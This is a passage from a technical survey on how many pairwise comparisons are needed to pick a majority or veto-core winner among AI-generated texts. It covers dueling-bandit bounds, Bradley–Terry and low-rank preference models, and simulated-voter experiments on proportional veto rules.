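Doubling the number of texts at least doubles nearly all of these bounds, even if the margins don't get any smaller.

| Goal | Bound, up to constants | Effect of doubling K |
|---|---|---|
| Near-best text, under the assumptions of Falahatgar and colleagues | K log(1/δ)/ε² | doubles |
| Condorcet winner, regret | K log T | doubles |
| Copeland winner with few losses, regret | K log K log T | slightly more than doubles |
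| Copeland winner, identification in the worst case | K² log(1/δ)/Δ² | quadruples |
| UCB-TS, regret in the worst case | K² log T | quadruples |
| Condorcet winner, by settling all its contests | H<sub>cw</sub>(δ) | doubles if the mix of margins stays the same |
| Condorcet winner, Karnin's search cost | at least K²/Δ², for the largest margin Δ | at least quadruples |

Every bound in the table grows without limit as K does. The bound of Saad and colleagues also grows, because each new text has to lose to another text. If no majority exceeds 75 percent and δ = 0.05, the lower bound they restate is at least six comparisons per rival on average, or 6 × 10<sup>100</sup> comparisons for 10<sup>100</sup> texts.

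The regret bounds become uninformative earlier. Regret is at most 1 per round, so over a million rounds it can't exceed a million. Even with a constant of 1, a bound of K log T exceeds a million once there are about 72,000 arms.

Margins are also unlikely to stay the same as the list grows. Suppose the winner's margins over K rivals are evenly spaced between 0 and 1/2. The smallest is then 1/(2K), which contributes 4K² to the sum in H<sub>cw</sub>. The whole sum is about 6.6K², or roughly 65,000 for 100 rivals and 6.6 million for 1,000. It grows faster than the number of contests because the closest contests become closer as K increases.

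With a tolerance, the number of answers needed does not grow as contests get closer. Checking that no rival beats the winner by more than 0.05 takes on the order of 400 log(1/δ) answers per rival. The total number of answers then grows in proportion to K, apart from a logarithmic factor that keeps the risk of error across all the checks below δ.

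## Filling in missing comparisons with a model of preferences

The bounds for noisy comparisons grow with the number of texts because votes on one text give no information about the others. The bounds can stop growing only if some assumption links the texts.

The most common assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. Each text x has a score s(x), and the share of voters who prefer x to y is σ(s(x) − s(y)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−u</sup>) is the logistic function. Equal scores give an even split, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring text 73 percent of the vote. Score differences add along a chain of comparisons, so odds multiply, and the model can fill in comparisons that nobody has made. If 60 percent of voters prefer x to y and 70 percent prefer y to z, the odds are 1.5 and 2.33. Multiplying them gives 3.5, so 78 percent should prefer x to z.

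The model rules out every majority cycle, because scores put the texts in order. It also rules out many electorates without cycles. In the earlier example, where a beats b by 51 to 49 and b beats c by 90 to 10, the model predicts that a beats c by about 90 to 10, but the actual result was 60 to 40.

### Scores from features

Estimating a separate score for every text still takes at least one comparison per text. To score texts that nobody has compared, the score has to depend on properties the texts share. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gopalan, 2020) describes each arm by d numbers, called features, and assumes that its score is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. For the library board, the features could be the Sunday hours and the annual fee. Once the two weights have been estimated from votes on a few proposals, the model predicts the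 result for every other pair of proposals.

The choice of features limits which preferences the model can represent. A weighted sum of hours and fee is always highest at an extreme, such as the longest possible hours, so it can't describe a town that wants exactly two hours. Adding the square of the hours as a third feature would fix that. For texts, the features could come from an embedding, but texts that the embedding places close together, such as the earlier pair of opposite sentences about Sunday opening, will get almost equal scores unless the weights are very large.

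Regret now means how far the average score of the two compared texts falls below the best score of any text. Saha and Gopalan's first algorithm keeps every text that could still be the best, given the uncertainty about the weights, and compares the two whose difference in score is most uncertain. Its regret over T rounds is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

The average regret per round is then of order d/√T, so reaching an average regret of 0.2 takes on the order of 25d² comparisons, or 2,500 for ten features and 25 million for an embedding with 1,000 numbers. These figures don't depend on how many texts there are. Near a tie, 0.2 points of score correspond to a majority margin of about 0.05. Confusing two nearly tied texts adds almost no regret.

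A second algorithm has regret of order √(dT log K) for K arms. This bound is better than the first algorithm's only when d exceeds log K, which is about 230 for 10<sup>100</sup> texts.

Convexity can also link responses, in place of features. In *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences*, Saha, Koren and Mansour (2022) assume that preferences follow a smooth convex function on a continuous set, where lower values are preferred. If answers follow a logistic model, their method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ comparisons to come within ε of the minimum, or 1/ε² if the function is strongly convex. This assumption could suit numerical choices such as hours and fees, but it doesn't suit text, because there is no text halfway between two others.

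### Richer score functions

Kernel methods replace the weighted sum with a measure of similarity between texts and assume that similar texts have similar scores. The bounds depend on the maximum information gain, γ<sub>T</sub>, which measures how much one can learn about the score function from T comparisons. This gain stays small if the function is smooth and the texts vary in only a few ways.

Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, estimate the score with a wide neural network. Their bound depends on an "effective dimension", roughly the number of independent directions spanned by the network's representations of the texts. The proof assumes a finite list of arms in each round and a network whose width grows with the length of that list. Verma and colleagues also compute the effective dimension from every pair available in every round, so it can make the bound depend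 on the number of arms.

Many of these bounds contain a constant, κ, which is one divided by the slope of the logistic curve at the most lopsided possible contest. The curve is steep near an even split, where a small change in score visibly changes the vote, and nearly flat when one text is far ahead. With a lead of ten points, the weaker text gets one vote in 22,000, and with eleven points one in 60,000, a difference no ordinary poll could detect. κ is about 11 if the largest majority is 90 percent, and about 22,000 if the largest lead is ten points. A list that contains both gibberish and sensible answers will have a very large κ.

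*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) reports that earlier linear methods had regret of order κd√T, and that one kernel method had regret of order κ²γ<sub>T</sub>√T. A later kernel method by Kayal and colleagues removed κ. The September 2026 paper confines κ to a term that hardly grows with T, for any class of bounded score functions.

Its algorithm, GINOP, first finds the function f in the class that best fits the answers so far. It then keeps all functions that fit nearly as well. For each pair of texts x and y, these functions give a range of possible score differences, and ω(x, y) is the width of that range. GINOP compares the pair with the largest value of f(x) + f(y) + ω(x, y), which favors pairs with high estimated scores and an uncertain score difference.

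Suppose drafts a, b and c have estimated scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, with widths of 0.3 for a and b, 1.5 for a and c, and 1.4 for b and c. Adding each pair's scores and width gives totals of 2.2, 2.7 and 2.5, so GINOP compares a with c, although c has the lowest estimated score. Comparing a with itself would total only 2.0, because the width is then zero. If later answers reduce the three widths to 0.05, 0.5 and 0.5, the totals fall to 1.95, 1.7 and 1.6. These are all below 2.0, so GINOP settles on a.

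As long as the true function is among those kept, the regret in any round is at most the width for the chosen pair. Total regret therefore depends on how often a comparison can still have a large width. The eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013, measures this. It is the length of the longest sequence of comparisons in which, for each comparison, some function in the class nearly matches the truth on all earlier ones but clearly differs from it on that one.

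With hours and fee as features, one comparison can reveal the weight on hours and another the weight on the fee. If the answers gave exact score differences, these two comparisons would determine the results of all others, so the dimension would be 2. For K texts with unrelated scores, the dimension would be K − 1. Ben Yahmed and colleagues' version of the dimension gives less weight to errors where the logistic curve is flat, so it does not depend on κ. For d features, their version is of order d, up to a logarithmic factor.

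GINOP's regret is of order √(T × E × log N) + κE² log N, where E is the eluder dimension and N is roughly the number of distinguishable functions in the class. For linear scores, this is d√T + κd³. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences can be as efficient as observing scores directly. This holds when T is large enough, but that may require a very large T. With ten features and a maximum lead of ten points, κd³ is about 22 million, and it stays the larger term until T reaches roughly 10<sup>12</sup>. The new bound still improves on κd√T. Regret can't exceed ten points per round. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the new bound falls below that limit after about two million rounds, compared with nearly 500 million for κd√T.

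In simulations with 30 arms and 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower regret than the existing methods except Kayal and colleagues', which did about as well. Thirty arms are too few to test whether performance depends on the number of arms. The bounds also cover only the number of comparisons, not the computation GINOP needs to find the best pair among all texts in every round. Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave efficient computation for general classes to future work, and a random draw from a generator will rarely return the pair that the rule selects.

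### When the scores miss the Condorcet winner

All these theorems assume that the vote shares follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose instead that 51 percent of voters rank three drafts in the order a, b, c and the other 49 percent rank them b, c, a. Draft a is the Condorcet winner, since it beats both b and c by 51 to 49.

| Draft | Share against a | Share against b | Share against c | Sum |
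|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| b | 0.49 | – | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| c | 0.49 | 0.00 | – | 0.49 |

If a pollster samples the three pairs equally often and fits Bradley–Terry scores by maximum likelihood, b comes first. The best fit makes each draft's predicted total equal its actual total, and drafts with higher scores have higher predicted totals. The scores therefore rank the drafts by Borda count, shown in the last column. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs. Fitting such scores to many people's answers is also a standard step in training language models on human feedback.

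In the example, the fitted model predicts that b beats a with 67 percent of the vote, but b actually gets 49 percent and loses. More answers won't correct this, because the calculation already uses the exact vote shares. A procedure meant to choose the majority winner therefore fails here, although Borda would have defended b, since every voter ranks b first or second and 49 percent rank a last.

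The result also depends on which pairs the pollster samples. The fitted scores put a first instead of b if nobody compares b with c, or if the generator never produces c. Including draft c can therefore change the winner from a to b, even though c loses to both.

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) likewise notes that a Bradley–Terry ranking may not match the Borda count when some pairs are compared more often than others. When sampling is uneven, Bradley–Terry can be better than a simple count of wins because it accounts for some texts having faced weaker opponents. But *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) shows that as the number of alternatives grows, smaller departures from the model are enough to make a Bradley–Terry ranking differ from the Borda ranking.

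### Models that keep cycles

A less restrictive model gives each text more than one number. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, start from the logarithm of the odds that i beats j. These values form a skew-symmetric matrix, meaning that swapping i and j reverses the sign. In the simplest case, each text i has two numbers, p<sub>i</sub> and q<sub>i</sub>, and the log-odds of i over j are p<sub>i</sub>q<sub>j</sub> − q<sub>i</sub>p<sub>j</sub>. If every q is 1, this is p<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>j</sub>, the Bradley–Terry model.

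If q can vary, the same formula allows cycles. When the library board's three drafts are equally spaced around a circle, with p and q as coordinates, x beats y, y beats z and z beats x by equal amounts. A radius of about 0.9 gives the board's two-thirds majorities. With three texts, one such term can reproduce any vote shares short of unanimity, and it can closely approximate the 51 to 49 example. Larger lists may need the sum of several terms.

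Lee and Chen assume that the matrix is approximately low-rank, meaning that a few terms account for most of it. They enforce this by limiting its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. The assumption rules out majorities with no pattern, such as a large tournament in which a coin flip decides each pair.

The method requires all pairs to have a similar chance of being compared, at least of order (log n)/n. For 1,000 texts, that is about 3,500 of the 499,500 pairs. With far fewer, the texts are likely to split into groups that no comparison connects. When this condition holds, the mean squared error of the estimated vote shares is at most of order C/√(np), where p is the chance of comparing a pair and C reflects the complexity of the matrix. Halving the error takes four times as many pairs, and a matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this rate in general.

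This error is an average over all pairs, so a bound on it is a weak guarantee for finding a winner. Among 1,000 texts, only 0.2 percent of the pairs include a given text, so the estimates could be wrong for all of that text's pairs with little effect on the average. Lee and Chen bound the error for every pair, but only under stronger assumptions, including that the matrix is exactly low-rank.

They tested the model on two sports, training and tuning it on 70 percent of the matches and predicting the rest:

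| Data | Players | Pairs that met in training | Correct predictions, low-rank model | Correct predictions, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *StarCraft II*, a strategy video game | 1,958 | 1.9% | 76.6% | 71.3% |
| Men's professional tennis | 723 | 6.4% | 65.2% | 65.8% |

The extra flexibility helped considerably in the game, where some strategies counter others, and cost little in tennis. Neither test involves texts or voters.

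Lee and Chen's model has no features, so it can't predict anything about a text that nobody has compared. *GL-LowPopArt* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) adds features in a model called bilinear dueling bandits. Each text has a list of features, and a single low-rank skew-symmetric matrix turns any two lists into the log-odds that one text is preferred to the other. The set of texts may be infinite, and preferences can still form cycles.

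Their algorithm first estimates the matrix, then commits to the text with the highest estimated Borda score, which here is the average chance of beating a text drawn uniformly from the whole set. They chose this target because a Borda winner always exists in their setting. Regret against it is of order T<sup>2/3</sup>, so halving the average regret takes eight times as many comparisons, whereas it would take four times as many if regret were of order √T. In the 51 to 49 example, the algorithm would choose b even though the model can represent a's victories. One could instead use the estimated matrix to look for a Condorcet winner, but the regret theorem would not cover that choice.

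### Ratings that aim for the Condorcet winner

Soft Condorcet Optimization also gives each alternative a single rating, but it penalises errors differently from Bradley–Terry. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, designed it to rank AI systems and game players from incomplete votes, each of which may rank only a few alternatives. When a vote puts x above y, the penalty is σ((r<sub>y</sub> − r<sub>x</sub>)/τ), where r is the rating and τ sets how sharp the curve is. The penalty is close to 0 if the ratings clearly agree with the vote and close to 1 if they clearly disagree, so the total smoothly approximates the number of disagreements. The Bradley–Terry penalty has no upper limit, so b's unanimous win over c can outweigh a's two narrow wins.

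With 100 voters in the 51 to 49 example, the penalty for a against b adds up to 49 + 2σ((r<sub>b</sub> − r<sub>a</sub>)/τ). Raising a's rating always lowers it, and the same is true for a against c. Lanctot and colleagues use this argument to prove that a Condorcet winner gets the highest allowed rating whenever the total penalty is at its global minimum. (Another alternative can share that rating if the allowed range is narrow.)

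The global minimum is hard to find because the penalty can have several local minima. An exact method may take exponential time, and it became numerically unstable with five or more alternatives. Ordinary gradient descent is not guaranteed to find it, but did well on 12,680 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public archive of preference data. When a Condorcet winner existed among up to 500 alternatives, it came first in 92 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the number of alternatives. With more than 500, it came first in 56 percent.

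The theorem concerns the Condorcet winner of the recorded votes. If the library board skips the contest between z and x, the method infers the result by assuming that a ranking exists, and so wrongly ranks x above z.

Two tests examined sparse data. In simulated contests among 20 players with true skill levels, the method recovered the true ranking best, or tied for best, when at least 59 percent of pairs had never met. This test favours any method that outputs a ranking, since a true ranking existed by design. The other test used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, with 52,958 players. On average, the method's ratings put 8.1 of the 21 pairs in a new game in the wrong order, compared with 8.34 for Elo, the chess rating system based on the Bradley–Terry formula, and 10.5 for guessing. The gain over Elo is small, and 8.1 is the lowest point on a test curve that later rose.

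| Model | Covers texts nobody compared | Can represent cycles | Main guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry with d features | yes | no | regret of order d√T |
| Bradley–Terry with a general class (GINOP) | yes | no | regret depends on eluder dimension and class size |
| Low-rank model with features | yes | yes | regret of order T<sup>2/3</sup> against the Borda winner |
| Low-rank model without features | no | yes | small average error if each text has about log n comparisons |
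| Soft Condorcet Optimization | no | no | recorded Condorcet winner on top at the global minimum |

Computing Soft Condorcet ratings from features would let them cover new texts as well, but the proof would no longer apply. The proof works by raising the winner's rating while leaving all the others unchanged. If ratings depend on shared features, raising one text's rating also raises those of similar texts, including some that most voters dislike.

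## Guarantees relative to a generator

Preference models keep the number of comparisons manageable by assuming that votes on some texts reveal something about others. Another approach makes no assumptions about preferences and only requires a text that beats all but a small share ε, such as 5 percent, of the generator's distribution D.

*A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts* (Jha and Zick, 2019) calls such a text a PAC Condorcet winner. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard in learning theory that requires a procedure to stay within the tolerance ε except with some small probability δ.

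### When one draw beats all the others

Suppose first that majorities never cycle, so the texts can be ranked. The best of m draws then fails the test only if every draw misses the top 5 percent of D. The chance of that is 0.95<sup>m</sup>, which falls below 5 percent at 59 draws. Jha and Zick prove that, in general, about (1/ε) log(1/δ) draws are enough, and point out that single-peaked preferences rule out cycles.

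For majorities that can cycle, their bound also depends on k, the size of the largest group of alternatives in which every pair belongs to some cycle of three. It grows only with the logarithm of k, but on an infinite set k can be infinite. The bound has to be this cautious because it covers any alternative that beats the whole sample, including one from outside it. A winner that is itself one of the draws needs a weaker argument. The following derivation is made here and does not come from their paper:

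1. Take a draw x that loses to more than a share ε of D. Each other draw fails to beat x with probability below 1 − ε, so all m − 1 of them fail with probability below (1 − ε)<sup>m−1</sup>.
2. Any of the m draws could be such an x. Adding up their chances gives m(1 − ε)<sup>m−1</sup>.

This is an upper bound on the probability that one draw beats all the others in the sample but loses to more than a fraction ε of D. For ε = 0.05, the bound falls below 5 percent at 159 draws. The number of possible texts doesn't appear in the formula, so the bound is the same for 10<sup>100</sup> texts as for an infinite set.

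The factor m is larger than necessary. It allows for every draw to be a text that loses to just over 5 percent of D, which can't happen, because one text's win is another's loss and the average text therefore loses to about half of D. In any group of texts that makes up a share s of D, the average member loses to s/2 of D within the group alone. So if the generator never returns the same text twice, the texts that lose to a share t or less make up at most 2t of D. Including this limit in the calculation reduces the requirement from 159 draws to 110.

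A text that loses to one other draw can also qualify, in which case the same union bound requires 213 draws. Allowing one loss helps if the best few texts in the sample form a small cycle.

Five percent is still a loose standard. If the chosen text loses to 5 percent of D, a critic who generates 14 more texts has a better than even chance of finding one that beats it. Reducing ε to 0.1 percent takes about 12,400 draws.

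### Adding the voters

So far we have assumed that each comparison returns the true majority verdict. With 159 texts, the knockout and check take at most 309 comparisons. If every vote share is at least 0.1 away from one half, 437 fresh votes per comparison, or up to about 135,000 in all, keep the chance of any wrong verdict below 5 percent. Sampling the texts adds another 5 percent risk, so the total risk of failure stays below 10 percent. If majorities are transitive, a plain knockout among 59 texts gives the same assurance with about 20,000 votes.

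The procedure gives a guarantee even when the margins are unknown. A text loses clearly to a rival if at least 60 percent of voters prefer the rival. With 437 votes per comparison, the chance that a clear loser wins any of the 309 polls is below 5 percent. The argument about draws also works with "loses clearly" in place of "loses", so a text that wins all its polls loses clearly to at most 5 percent of D, with the same total risk of error. When some comparisons are nearly tied, the polls may find no winner even though one exists.

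None of these numbers depends on the size of the electorate, as is often the case in polling. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) shows that the number of sampled votes needed to predict a plurality winner depends on neither the number of voters nor the number of candidates. But plurality voters have to name their favourite from the whole list of candidates, and here the list of responses is too long for anyone to read.

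### Cycles and the limit of one half

When majorities cycle, there may be no draw that beats all the others. Some draw must still win at least half of its contests within the sample, because the average share of wins is one half. The draw with the most wins is called the Copeland leader. For any given draw, the chance that its share of wins in the sample exceeds its true share by t or more is at most e<sup>−2(m−1)t²</sup>. Summing this bound over the m draws shows that the leader beats at least 1/2 − t of D, except with probability at most m·e<sup>−2(m−1)t²</sup>. For t = 0.05 and a 5 percent risk, this takes 2,134 draws, and comparing all the pairs takes about 2.3 million majority verdicts.

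That is a lot for a text that beats 45 percent of D, and no rule can guarantee a text that beats more than half. Suppose a town is choosing when to start a 24-hour public reading. Residents become free at times spread evenly around the clock, and each wants the reading to start as soon as possible after she is free. If the choice is between 9:00 and 15:00, only the residents who become free in those six hours prefer 15:00, so 9:00 wins by 75 percent to 25. Similarly, every starting time beats all the times in the 12 hours after it and loses to all those in the 12 hours before. If the generator draws times uniformly, every starting time loses to half of D. Doing better requires a lottery or a short list instead of a single alternative.

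The clock also illustrates the bound for sample winners, m(1 − ε)<sup>m−1</sup>. If we draw five times of day, one of them beats the other four whenever all five fall within the same 12 hours. This happens with probability 5/16, which is exactly the bound for m = 5 and ε = 1/2. Every one of these winners loses to half of D.

The 5 percent risk is thus the chance of drawing a misleading sample, and it is little help in judging how far to trust a winner once one has appeared. A sample of 159 draws from the clock will almost certainly have no winner, and the procedure correctly reports none. A town that kept drawing small samples until one had a winner would get no guarantee.

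### A guarantee for minorities

Under all these results, 51 percent of the voters can decide everything. Chooi and colleagues want a statement that reflects common ground, so they start from the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. In that theory, a group with a given share of the voters can veto the same share of the alternatives.

Their version measures alternatives by their probability under D. A coalition with a share t of the voters ε-blocks a statement if the statements that all its members prefer to it have total probability above 1 − t + ε. The ε-proportional veto core contains every statement that no coalition ε-blocks. With ε = 0, a coalition of 30 percent of the voters can block a statement if more than 70 percent of D consists of statements that all its members prefer.

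For example, the three members of the earlier committee rank four drafts in the orders a, b, c, d; b, c, d, a; and c, d, a, b. Suppose the generator returns each draft equally often. Each member is a third of the voters, so she can block a draft if she prefers more than two thirds of the drafts to it, which is true only of her last choice. The members therefore block d, a and b respectively, and no pair or trio can block c, so the core is {c}.

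The critical ε of a statement is the smallest tolerance at which nobody can block it, so lower is better. In the committee it is 0 for c, 1/12 for b, 1/6 for a, and 1/4 for d. Draft d does worst because all three members prefer c to it, and c makes up a quarter of D. Chooi and colleagues compute the critical ε for longer lists with a polynomial-time network-flow algorithm.

For any positive ε, the statements in the core make up at least a share ε of D. To prove this, let each of the n voters in turn delete her least favourite (1 − ε)/n of D from what is left. A share ε remains, and no coalition can ε-block any statement in it, because the coalition's own deletions would have removed that statement. With ε = 0, the core can be empty. This happens in the earlier example of voters who all prefer larger whole numbers if the generator can return every number, because all voters together block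 each number in favour of the next.

### Finding a statement in the core

The core has probability at least ε, so when ε = 0.05, about 60 draws will include a member of the core with at least 95 percent probability. Identifying which draw is in the core is harder.

The algorithm draws a list of statements, picks a random voter, and deletes the statement on the list that she likes least. It repeats this with a new random voter each time until one statement is left. Suppose some coalition among the chosen voters could block the survivor within the sample. Each time one of its members had a turn, she deleted something she liked less than the survivor, so none of the coalition's deletions came from the set of statements it prefers to the survivor. The remaining statements are then too few for that set to be large enough to block, which contradicts the assumption.

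The last step is to connect the sample with the whole population. There are far too many coalitions to check that the sample represents each of them well, so Chooi and colleagues use the same kind of shortcut as in the bound for sample winners. For each drawn statement outside the ε-core, they fix one coalition and one set of statements that block it. The sample then has to represent only these pairs well, and there is at most one pair per draw. The required number of draws is therefore of order log(1/(εδ))/ε² and does not depend on the number of voters or possible statements.

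For ε = δ = 0.05, the formula for the veto algorithm gives about 48,000 statements and the same number of requests for a voter's least favourite. If voters can only compare two statements at a time, finding and deleting the worst statement in each successive list takes about 1.1 billion comparisons. The majority procedure above needs 135,000 comparisons but may end without a winner, whereas the veto algorithm always returns a statement. The formula's constants come from the proof, and much smaller samples worked well in the experiments.

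The order 1/ε² can't be improved. Suppose there are only two statements, each preferred by half of the voters. If the generator returns one of them with probability slightly above 1/2 + ε, only that statement is in the core. Identifying it takes on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² draws, for the same reason that close votes take many answers to settle. If the generator is instead evenly balanced and the electorate slightly unbalanced, the same bound applies to the number of questions to voters.

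Generating a good statement therefore takes on the order of 1/ε draws, and identifying one takes on the order of 1/ε². The majority guarantee avoids most of this gap when one draw beats all the others. If that draw's true share of defeats exceeded ε, it would be unlikely to remain undefeated after a few multiples of 1/ε draws. When no draw beats all the others, the Copeland leader has some defeats, so the procedure must estimate its share of defeats precisely, and the number of draws needed rises to order 1/t² again.

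Chooi and colleagues also prove that finding an exact member of the core for n voters and m statements can take nm/2 comparisons. When there is one more statement than voters, the veto procedure uses exactly that many. But this bound applies to the exact core of the sample, and a method that used the tolerance earlier might need fewer comparisons.

### Tests with simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues tested the idea on six political topics, using gpt-5-mini to simulate voters. Each run used 100 personas from a set designed to reflect the US population. The model wrote one statement for each persona, then ranked all 100 statements from each persona's point of view. D was uniform over the 100 statements. Each voting rule was given only 20 random voters' rankings of 20 random statements and selected one of those statements. Its score was the critical ε of the selected statement among all 100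 voters and statements, averaged over up to 40 samples per topic.

Besides standard rules, they tested Veto by Consumption, a method by Ianovski and Kondratev that always picks from the core of the sample. They also had a language model write a new statement, giving it varying amounts of information. The last column of the table shows results for some of the tests repeated with conservative personas only.

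| Method | Abortion | Electoral College | Trust in institutions | Abortion, conservative voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by Consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0014 | 0.0013 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0023 | 0.0025 | – |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0040 | 0.0033 | – |
| Instant-runoff voting | 0.0203 | 0.0233 | 0.0050 | – |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0460 | 0.0128 | – |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0108 | 0.0072 | 0.1751 |
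| New statement, from topic only | 0.0103 | 0.0093 | 0.0200 | 0.2775 |
| New statement, from the 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.0108 | 0.0238 | 0.2313 |
| New statement, from statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0053 | 0.0095 | 0.1980 |
| New statement, from personas | 0.0030 | 0.0060 | 0.0105 | 0.1065 |

Twenty voters and twenty statements were enough for Veto by Consumption to score almost perfectly, although the theorem would require thousands of each. Plurality did worse than a random choice on all three topics in the table. The model's own statements did fairly well on abortion when the personas covered the whole population. When all the voters were conservative, most of the model's statements did worse than a random statement, and even a model that knew the voters' personas scored about 80 times worse than Veto by Consumption.

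The Schulze row matters most for majority rule, because Schulze, which the Habermas machine uses, always picks the Condorcet winner of the sample if there is one. Its average critical ε on abortion is only about 0.01, though that is more than ten times the average for Veto by Consumption. In three quarters of the samples on that topic, its choice had a critical ε below 0.01. Its worst cases were much higher, at around 0.14, as were Borda's. On this evidence, a majority rule usually does little harm to a minority but occasionally does a lot.

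The experiment was a fairly weak test of that harm because the prompt asked each persona for a statement that would bridge different viewpoints, so the rules were choosing among texts that already aimed at compromise. The simulated rankings were also sensitive to how the model was asked for them. When it instead gave each statement a score, its rankings in one setting were almost exactly the reverse of the order in which it had read the statements. Chooi and colleagues reduced this problem by having the model repeatedly pick its ten favourite and ten least favourite statements. They also compared the rules on real data from PrefLib, including local elections in Poland and the Eurovision Song Contest, using full rankings without sampling. The rules came out in the same order, from Veto by Consumption down to plurality.

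### Majorities against vetoes

The objection that majority rules let a bare majority override a minority doesn't depend on how often this happens. Chooi and colleagues think a claim to have found common ground should hold for every group.

Suppose a town has two camps, of 51 and 49 percent, and the members of each camp share the same preferences. The generator writes each text from the viewpoint of a random resident. Both camps prefer their own texts to the other camp's, and they rank the larger camp's texts in opposite orders. The larger camp's favourite text is then the Condorcet winner, although the other 49 percent rank it last. The ε-proportional veto core with ε = 0.01 excludes it. The core contains 2 percent of D, all written from the larger camp's viewpoint. The larger camp ranks these texts below at least 94 percent of its own, while the smaller camp ranks them above at least 94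 percent of the larger camp's texts.

A majoritarian can accept that outcome as a reasonable compromise and still object to what the core permits in other cases. Suppose there are 100 voters and 101 statements. Everybody ranks statement d second to last, and each of the other 100 statements is the last choice of exactly one voter. One of those statements, c, is the first choice of the other 99 voters. Each voter is 1 percent of the electorate and can block her last choice, so the exact core contains only d. Yet d loses to every other statement by 99 votes to 1. A tolerance of 0.0001 is enough to admit c, but no tolerance removes d. A statement can therefore be guaranteed to lie in the core even though almost everybody dislikes it.

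Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) give an example of this kind in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, in which no voter approves of d and all but one approve of each alternative. They study which options a society should consent to when voters report both a ranking and the options they find acceptable. Their disapproval veto core is more permissive than Moulin's, because only voters who disapprove of an option can help block it. It accepted at least one option without majority approval in 52 of 319 cases where people had ranked AI-generated answers to ethical prompts, and in all nine of their real political elections. In the typical election, 4 percent of voters approved of the least popular option it accepted.

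A version of the top cycle that takes approvals into account is a majority-based concept whose axioms give no veto power to any group smaller than half. In tests, it selected an option that the disapproval veto core would block in only 24 of 1,048 cases, all of them among the 600 computer-generated ones. Accepting whatever a majority approved violated the same standard far more often, in 50 of the 319 cases with AI-generated answers and in 37 of the 60 based on a survey about kidney transplants. Rules that compare options with each other may thus protect minorities better than their axioms guarantee, though these tests used lists of at most 100 options and don't guarantee the same protection for texts nobody has seen.

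Dong and colleagues propose a compromise, the approval-weighted veto core, which measures a coalition's size relative to the number of voters who approve of the option it wants to block. If 30 percent object and the other 70 percent approve, the objectors have a blocking power of 30/70, or 43 percent. A majority that disapproves of an option can always block it, so the rule cannot select an option like d. Using this rule with a generator would require asking voters which texts they find acceptable as well as which they prefer.

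### Choosing the generator

Majority and veto guarantees both measure alternatives by their share of D, so changing the generator can change whether either one holds. The table uses the committee and its four drafts again. The even generator produces each draft 25 percent of the time, while the skewed one produces draft a 97 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent.

| Draft | Loses to, even generator | Critical ε, even generator | Loses to, skewed generator | Critical ε, skewed generator |
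|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% of D | 0.17 | 2% of D | 0 |
| b | 25% of D | 0.08 | 97% of D | 0.64 |
| c | 25% of D | 0 | 1% of D | 0.31 |
| d | 50% of D | 0.25 | 2% of D | 0.32 |

The veto core has moved from c to a, although no preference has changed. The member who ranks a first can now block c on her own, because she prefers 98 percent of D to it. Draft d passes the majority test at ε = 0.05 because it beats a and therefore 97 percent of D, yet all three members prefer c to d.

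The dependence on D helps with the insult that a model writes once in a hundred draws. A minority of 2 percent can block the insult because its members prefer the other 99 percent of D. Chooi and colleagues see this dependence as an advantage over rules like Schulze, which ignore how many copies of a statement there are. They use D to measure how much influence each coalition deserves, so voters need to find D broadly acceptable.

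Weighting all alternatives equally is also a choice of distribution. Suppose the alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1, 99 voters like only 0, and one voter likes only 1. A uniform draw will almost never return either number that anybody wants. Chooi and colleagues suggest several other choices: a base model, which may be politically more moderate than one trained further to be an assistant; a model tuned for neutrality; or, as in their experiments, texts written from the viewpoint of random voters. In theory, one could also weight each alternative by its total utility to the voters. An alternative is then the only member of the core if more than 1/2 + ε of the voters rank it first and it has more than half of the total utility.

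*Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) studies the same choice for a finite list of weighted candidates. Equal weights give Moulin's core and strong protection for minorities. Weighting each candidate by its share of first-place votes favours the majority, because a candidate ranked first by 51 percent of voters then has enough weight for those voters to block all the others.

These weights also affect how well the outcome serves voters overall. In a spatial model with first-place weights, the total distance from the voters to any candidate in the core is at most three times the smallest possible total, and no deterministic rule has a better worst case. With equal weights and m candidates, it can be up to 2m − 1 times the smallest total, or 31 times for 16 candidates.

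Under first-place weights, a candidate whom nobody ranks first has zero weight and can't help to block anyone, so the core may keep a candidate whom every voter ranks below another. Rossi fixes this by adding a tiny amount to every weight. Like a candidate with zero weight, a text that the generator never writes has no effect on the guarantee, even if every voter would prefer it.

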